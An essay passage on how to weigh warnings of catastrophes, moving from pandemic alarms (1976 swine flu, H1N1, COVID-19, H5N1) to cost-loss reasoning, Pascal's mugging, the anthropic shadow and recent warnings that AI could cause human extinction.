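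The assembly reached its verdict before anyone knew how many people had died. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by the summer of 2010. In 2012 a team led by Fatimah Dawood of CDC estimated that about 284,500 people had died (range 151,700 to 575,400), about 80% of them under 65. By the estimates of the time, an ordinary flu season killed a similar number, but mostly old people, so the pandemic took many more years of life than an ordinary season did.

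WHO was right that there was a pandemic, and the alarm was false only for those who had taken the word to mean something like the 1918 pandemic. The criticism of its secrecy was fair, but the charge that it had vastly overrated the danger relied on a death count about 15 times too low. Tide gauges usually show the height of a tsunami within a day, but a reasonable estimate of how bad this pandemic had been took three years.

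### Early 2020

COVID-19 was a real disaster, and WHO later estimated that it had caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. In January and February 2020 many journalists and politicians compared it to seasonal flu. The investor Paul Graham suggested that they felt safe doing so because most of their predictions were vague or too far off to check (Graham 2020).

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander offered a different explanation in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that the pandemic had been hard to predict, so failing to predict it was excusable. On 20 February, a group of forecasters with excellent records put the chance of 200,000 cases within a month at only 3%, but that number was reached. The stock market had hit a record high eight days earlier. Alexander thought it inexcusable to treat "probably not" as a reason to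 do nothing. He argued that if experts had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, headlines should have led with that figure, and governments should have weighed the burden of precautions against that risk.

His evidence that people with the same beliefs can act differently is a survey he had run on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Frequent users, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, gave the procedure a 12% chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in being frozen gave it 15%. The first group thought a small chance of a great benefit was worth the price, while the second seems to have treated anything under 50% as a no.

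The argument works better for some precautions than for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic would cost a country $10 trillion and that acting early would prevent a fifth of the loss. Early action is then worth up to $200 billion at a 10% chance of a pandemic and up to $60 billion at a 3% chance. Buying masks and tests would cost far less than either. But if closing schools and shops cost $150 billion a month, the 10% chance would justify about six weeks of it and the 3% chance less than two. Alexander thought that quarantine and social distancing would have been worthwhile at 10% or 20%, which is plausible only if the closures were short or prevented a large share of the loss. A short closure also gives a country time to learn more, which is valuable in an epidemic because cases that double every three days multiply a thousandfold in a month.

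He also does not know what probabilities the journalists or their experts had in mind, so he can't rule out that they thought the danger negligible. In a follow-up post, *Open Thread 152*, he reported objections from readers. They said that some independent epidemiologists had been right early, and that many of the clever outsiders he praised had spoken up only in late February or early March, when parts of the press were also changing their minds.

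Alexander admires the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare for COVID-19 in February 2020. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, citing a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. He does not count this as a failed prediction, because she had said only that a million cases might happen and that the world should prepare. He adds that warnings like hers may have helped to contain the outbreak, another example of the prevention paradox. He is mostly right, but if a warning can never count against the person who gave it, it should not count in their favour either. How much the Ebola outcome counts against Tufekci depends on what probability she meant by "might".

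### Did earlier alarms slow the response?

*Reflections* predicted in 1978 that the CDC would face accusations of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. It is hard to show that this happened in 2020, because the officials who hesitated had many other reasons.

The swine flu affair may have influenced later officials through their training. An essayist in The Hedgehog Review (2020) recalls it as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum at Harvard's Kennedy School, which trains many American officials. People who learned in class that a famous alarm had been a fiasco may have been slower to raise one themselves, but one essayist's memory is weak evidence for this.

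The French mask stockpile is better evidence. France held well over a billion masks around 2010, after its health minister had bought heavily for the H1N1 pandemic. The minister was also mocked for ordering 94 million vaccine doses. At the start of 2020 the state had fewer than 200 million masks, and hospitals soon ran short. The mockery may have discouraged later ministers from replacing old stock. But masks also expire, and the government had meanwhile decided that employers should buy their own, so the earlier alarm was probably only one of several causes.

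Evidence from East Asia points the other way. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2003, far fewer than many had feared, and Taiwan used what it had learned to respond quickly to COVID-19 in 2020. South Korea did the same with lessons from MERS, another coronavirus disease, which killed 38 people there in 2015. Both places had seen deaths at home, so people there may have remembered the outbreaks as narrow escapes, whereas most Europeans and Americans had never met anyone with either disease.

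### H5N1 and the missing all-clear

A tsunami warning usually ends within a day or two, once sea-level gauges have settled, but a pandemic alarm has no such clear end. Officials stopped the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme because of the vaccine's side effects, not because they had found that the danger had passed. WHO declared the H1N1 pandemic over in August 2010, but the virus still circulates every winter.

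The alarm over H5N1 bird flu has lasted longer than either. Sencer and Millar quote a 2005 newspaper article by two US senators, one of them Barack Obama, about stopping an avian flu pandemic. Since 2024 the virus has also spread among American dairy cattle. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) counted 76 human H5 infections in the United States between April 2024 and 27 November 2026, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Of those infected, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry on farms or during culls. Three of the 74 people with CDC-confirmed infections died, or 4%, but the true death rate is probably lower because mild infections are easy to miss.

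Five of the cases came in October and November 2026, in Washington State and Oregon. One patient, a dairy worker with other health problems, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. Investigators found no spread to the patients' contacts. By that measure H5N1 is a weaker warning sign than the Fort Dix outbreak, where hundreds of recruits seem to have caught the virus from one another. But H5N1 has had far more chances to adapt, and *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* (Gray, 2026) reports experts' concern that it could mix with seasonal flu and produce a virus that spreads between people.

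CDC, ECDC and WHO all rate the current risk from H5N1 to the general public as low. For people in contact with infected animals, CDC rates it as moderate to high, and the other two as low to moderate. These ratings describe the current risk of infection, not the chance that H5N1 will cause a pandemic in the next year, which a government would need to know to decide how much vaccine to buy. For about two decades the United States has stockpiled H5 vaccine without offering it to the general public, which is roughly the separation between buying vaccine and giving it that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted in 1976.

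The absence of an H5N1 pandemic so far is only modest evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. If the chance had been 2% a year since 2005, the probability of no H5N1 pandemic by now would be 65%. At 10% a year, it would be 11%. The record therefore counts against the view that a pandemic was likely within a few years, but hardly at all against the view that a 2% yearly chance was enough to justify keeping vaccine in stock.

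## Does the tsunami argument hold for catastrophes that have never happened?

The argument is strong enough to justify modest precautions against a catastrophe with no precedent. It can't show whether drastic ones are worthwhile, because that depends on the catastrophe's probability, which nobody can check.

Suppose a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. If each life is valued at $1 million, a tenth of the American figure because most countries are poorer, the loss is $8 quadrillion. Under the cost-loss rule, a $10 billion precaution that removes one-hundredth of the danger is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above one in 8,000. At exactly that chance, 7,999 of every 8,000 such alarms would be false, so a list of past false alarms would prove very little.

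### What tsunami warning can rely on

This reasoning worked partly because of the particular features of tsunamis. The table compares tsunamis with a large asteroid strike, which nobody has seen but whose probability scientists can calculate, and with human extinction caused by AI.

| | Tsunami | Large asteroid | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Known from past tsunamis | Calculated from smaller impacts | Unknown |
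| Chances to check the warnings | Several a decade | Almost none | None |
| Cost of acting | A lost day or two | Telescopes and staff | Possibly years of lost progress |
| All-clear | Tide gauges, usually within two days | The asteroid's calculated path | None |

Without a base rate, officials have to guess the probability. Without repeated trials, they can't find out whether their guesses are any good.

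Repetition also makes the cost-loss rule easier to accept. A governor who evacuates 100 times at a 2% chance will probably see the policy work during a real tsunami, but someone who guards against a single unlikely catastrophe will probably see no benefit from the money spent. The rule still makes sense if a government faces many different dangers. With 50 unrelated dangers, each with a 2% chance of being real, there is a 64% chance that at least one is.

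The table leaves out that people can escape a tsunami by walking uphill, which is too obvious on a coast to mention. A tsunami warning also comes with an evacuation map. After a researcher left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had not told people what to do about it. For a new danger, people may disagree about which precautions would help, and even about which would make things worse.

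### Probabilities that nobody can check

Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or by calculating it from a theory they trust. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because nothing similar has happened and no theory can be used to calculate a probability from technical progress and political decisions. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

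They accept that asteroids are different. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Scientists can therefore give a well-founded probability for an event that is unprecedented in human history.

For AI, the guesses differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters said 1% or less.

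Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records cannot show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show with the logarithmic score that the first is better. But this assumes that the two answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, and every true probability was below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. It would be harder to find 1,400 questions that are informative about AI. Their objection seems right on this point, since skill at forecasting rare floods, for example, may not carry over to AI.

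They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and among researchers who worry about its safety, a high estimate can show commitment.

The strongest reply is that officials have to decide anyway, and leaving out a probability estimate does not make them more careful. In 1976 the American health secretary was told only that the probability was unknown. His advisers' rough range would have been more useful to him.

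A range can also show which decisions depend on the disagreement. Here are two invented precautions against the $8 quadrillion loss.

| | One-off cost | Share of the danger removed | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap step | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
| Drastic step | $10 trillion | 10% | 1.25% |

The cheap step is worthwhile by a wide margin on either group's median estimate. The drastic step is worthwhile on the AI experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies, which are the ones they mainly want to stop. The figures for how much of the danger each step would remove are also guesses, and probably no better than the probabilities.

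In comments below the essay, one reader pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a confident forecast about something unprecedented. Another noted that an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth does not depend on what people do unless they try to deflect it, while AI is dangerous only if people build it. An estimate of 3% may therefore already include the precautions that its author expects others to take, so a government that relaxed because the estimate was low could make it wrong.

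### When the stakes do all the work

Any method that multiplies probability by loss has a weakness, which Yudkowsky (2007) named *Pascal's Mugging*. In Bostrom's (2009) version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is almost 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

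The trick works because the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for Pascal's disbelief. Somebody who warns of a catastrophe can do the same by counting people who have not been born. If extinction would also prevent eight trillion future lives, the threshold for the $10 billion precaution falls from one in 8,000 to about one in eight million. With enough future lives, even the least plausible story would justify the expense.

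This is surprisingly hard to avoid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

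They prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It recommends giving up a certain good, however large, for a minute chance of something vast enough.
- It sometimes allows refusing an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Nobody has a rule that handles all such cases well, so failing at one in 10 quadrillion doesn't count particularly against the tsunami argument. In practice, serious warnings don't involve probabilities that small. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any high-stakes case, whatever the probability. A 3% chance of a catastrophe is higher than the chance at which Italy puts a coast on alert.

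A rough test for a warning is whether the case for acting still holds when we count only people now alive. Beckstead and Thomas would object to limiting the loss this way, since they doubt there is a maximum to how bad an outcome can be. But someone who warns of a one-in-a-million danger and has to count trillions of future people to justify acting is asking for more trust than someone who doesn't need to.

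When a precaution has only a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe, it is also unclear whether it helps or harms. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe may have a similar chance of causing one in a way nobody has thought of.

### An alarm that never ends

Hawaii's evacuations cost tens of millions of dollars each and were over within a day, but precautions against a catastrophe that could come at any time have to last as long as the danger does.

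Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is a chance of about one in 20,000 each year, and the AI experts' 3% is about one in 2,600. If the $10 billion precaution protects people only for the year in which they pay for it, it is worthwhile only when the yearly chance is above one in 8,000. The AI experts' estimate is high enough to justify paying every year, but the superforecasters' is not, although both would justify a single payment that gave protection until 2100.

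Precautions can do harm beyond the money they cost. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software, from general release. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that lasting controls on such models could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and could help attackers by diverting money and political attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems. An emergency power that lasts only a day can do little damage of this kind.

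The danger may also fade without anyone noticing. After a tsunami warning, a flat line on the tide gauges shows that the danger has passed. For most unprecedented dangers, nobody has agreed on what evidence would show this, and the people who raised the alarm often decide when it is over. Giving the precaution an end date helps, because its supporters then have to make the case again to extend it.

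### All the predictions that failed

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. Suppose there were 200 such predictions, all wrong. If each had a one-in-20 chance of coming true, the probability of all 200 failing would be about one in 30,000. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance, it would be 82%. The record is therefore strong evidence against believing the next such prediction, but only weak evidence against giving it a one-in-1,000 chance, which is still eight times the probability needed to justify the cheap precaution.

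Scott Alexander, who defended the people who had warned about COVID-19, has also written about the danger of relying on such a record. He imagines a security guard who learns that noises are almost always the wind and stops checking. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop might as well have no guard. In another story, a queen keeps experts to watch a volcano that erupts about once in 1,000 years. Some study the lava and occasionally raise the alarm, while others always say that all is well. She promotes the second group because they are never wrong, and after five centuries no real experts are left.

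He agrees that the sceptical rule is nearly always right, and the stories don't make any particular alarm more likely to be true. But they do show that a sceptic who applies the rule without examining the case adds no information. If ten experts dismiss a danger only because such dangers never materialise, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the rule itself. A useful sceptic has examined the particular case and can explain what is wrong with it.

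Extinction complicates the tsunami argument, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. In their 2010 paper, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this the *Anthropic Shadow*. In their simplest example, there is an even chance of one gigantic volcanic eruption in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets in that position, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. So 550 planets would still have people, and only 50 of those, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no population would ever find one in its past, however dangerous its planet. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the chance of events that would certainly kill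 everyone.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the survivors have overlooked their own survival as evidence. Suppose there are another 1,000 planets where the chance of the eruption is only 1%, so that about 991 still have people. Being alive favours the safer group by 991 to 550, a factor of 1.8, and finding no eruption in the record favours it by a further factor of 1.1. The product is 1.98, the same factor that an observer on Mars, in no danger either way, would calculate from seeing no eruption (99% against 50%). The evidence from being alive therefore cancels the bias from seeing only survivors' records, and the historical record is a fair guide after all.

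Thomas seems to be right if people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers deny this, because people could never have observed their own absence.

The dispute hardly matters for most failed alarms. The year-2000 problem and the 1976 swine flu would have left plenty of witnesses even if the predictions had come true, so missing observers can't excuse those predictions. The dispute also matters little for AI, because people have lived with powerful AI for only a few years, and such a short quiet period would be weak evidence on either view. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural dangers. For asteroids, astronomers can get around the problem by counting the ones still in orbit.

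### Who dares to warn

A record of failed alarms would be easy to dismiss if people heard only from the overconfident, and there is some evidence that careful people keep quiet. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could urge the government to spend $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus killed even a million people, valued at $10 million each, the vaccine would be worth $500 billion on average. Participants rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 out of 7 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

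Another study tested whether low probability was the reason. Participants planned to warn of a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others a 99% chance of killing a million, so the average number of deaths was about the same. Those warning of the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. In a third study, 500 AI researchers were more afraid of criticism for raising an unlikely but severe danger from advanced AI than for raising a likely and milder one (3.56 against 2.96).

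These were imagined situations, and the differences were under one point on a seven-point scale. Even the named experts were slightly more willing than not to warn. Still, the fear has some basis, since judges and lawyers in one of the studies considered a warning less justified if the danger had not happened. People who gave a probability with their warning lost less trust when nothing happened, which is a good reason to include a probability.

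Expert silence is therefore only modest evidence of safety. AI researchers may now face pressure to warn as well as pressure to stay silent, since Narayanan and Kapoor describe a group in which alarm earns respect. The studies also found that people were much readier to warn once somebody else had, so a sudden burst of warnings is less informative than it looks. It may reflect one person's courage more than any new discovery.

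### Two warnings about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write convincing fake news, and published only its smallest version. MIT Technology Review reported that summer that some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November. When it released the last one, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

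People often cite OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 as a false alarm. It was one if OpenAI meant that releasing the model would probably do serious harm, but like most people who warn, the company gave no probability. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the delay as time to study risks and benefits between one version and the next. If that was the purpose, a harmless outcome was always likely, and the precaution delayed the full release by nine months. The lack of known harm in those months is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because the full model was not yet available to misuse and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

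The better criticism is that the precaution could not have achieved much. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers reproduced all or part of GPT-2 during 2019, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

Anyone who had learned from GPT-2 that warnings about a model's dangers are marketing would have been wrong about Mythos. When Anthropic held Mythos back seven years later, there was evidence that it had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts the two cases.

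The warning of September 2026 included a probability. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and added that there was no plan yet for controlling AI much more capable than people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that other well-known researchers supported the warning.

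Cal Newport, a computer scientist, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that runaway AI self-improvement was months away. That failed prediction counts heavily against the engineer, who was certain, but hardly at all against Hubinger, a different person who gave a probability. A decade without a catastrophe would not refute Hubinger either, since he gives that outcome a nearly 90% chance.

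Hubinger knows how well Anthropic's safety methods work, which outsiders don't, but nobody has a base rate for what happens if they fail, so his being an insider is not enough reason to believe his figure. His estimate is far above the tournament's, but the tournament is four years old and AI has advanced a great deal since. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess novel risks, recommends listening to experts particularly when their message is unwelcome, and watching for people with an interest in discrediting them. By that standard, employees who say that their own company's product might kill everyone deserve a hearing.

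The kind of warning also matters. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about future AI that improves itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). His warning resembles the Japanese government's estimate, before 2011, of a 99% chance of a large earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. People respond to such a forecast by building sensors and escape routes and deciding in advance which reading will set off the sirens, not by evacuating the coast for 30 years.

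### Acting without an agreed probability

People who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on what would change their minds. Suppose one official puts the danger at 0.1% and another at 10%, and they name in advance an observation that would be 20 times as likely if the danger were real. If they then see it, the first official should move to about 2% and the second to about 69%. Both estimates are then above 1.25%, the point at which the drastic step in the invented example becomes worthwhile, though they still differ by a factor of 35. Fixing the trigger in advance also stops either official from reinterpreting the evidence afterwards.

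OpenAI came close to setting a trigger in August 2019, when it said that misuse of the half-sized GPT-2 model, or a partner's findings, might change its plan to release the full one. But it did not say how much misuse would be enough, or who would judge. A more useful trigger would specify a test, the result that counts and what happens then, and leave the judgement to somebody who doesn't lose money if the trigger is met. Even then, people may not act on it. In 2010, only 64% of the Japanese municipalities that had written evacuation criteria followed them.

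A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. CDC staff opposed stockpiling the 1976 vaccine because an epidemic might spread faster than the vaccine could be given out. Hubinger worries that AI may soon develop and improve itself. If that happened quickly, the trigger would have to be an early, ambiguous sign, so there would be more false alarms, as there are on coasts close to a fault.

Graded alert levels make those false alarms less disruptive. A weak sign might only have to be reported, a stronger one might require outside testing, and only the strongest might require a halt. Each level should describe one thing. WHO's pandemic phases measured how far a virus had spread, but the public thought they measured how deadly it was.

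Some steps need no trigger because they would be useful anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan in November 2026, takes a middle position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt. They consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected defence. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would help against ordinary criminals, but far less against the disaster Hubinger has in mind. One reader who commented on the 2024 essay argued that policies should also do good if the risk is high.

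Delay often does less harm than any other precaution, provided it can be undone. A company that withholds an AI model for six months can still publish it, but nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

None of this would satisfy somebody who shares Hubinger's estimate. The hypothetical $10 trillion step would prevent losses worth eight times its cost if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, but less than a third of its cost if the chance were the superforecasters' 0.38%.
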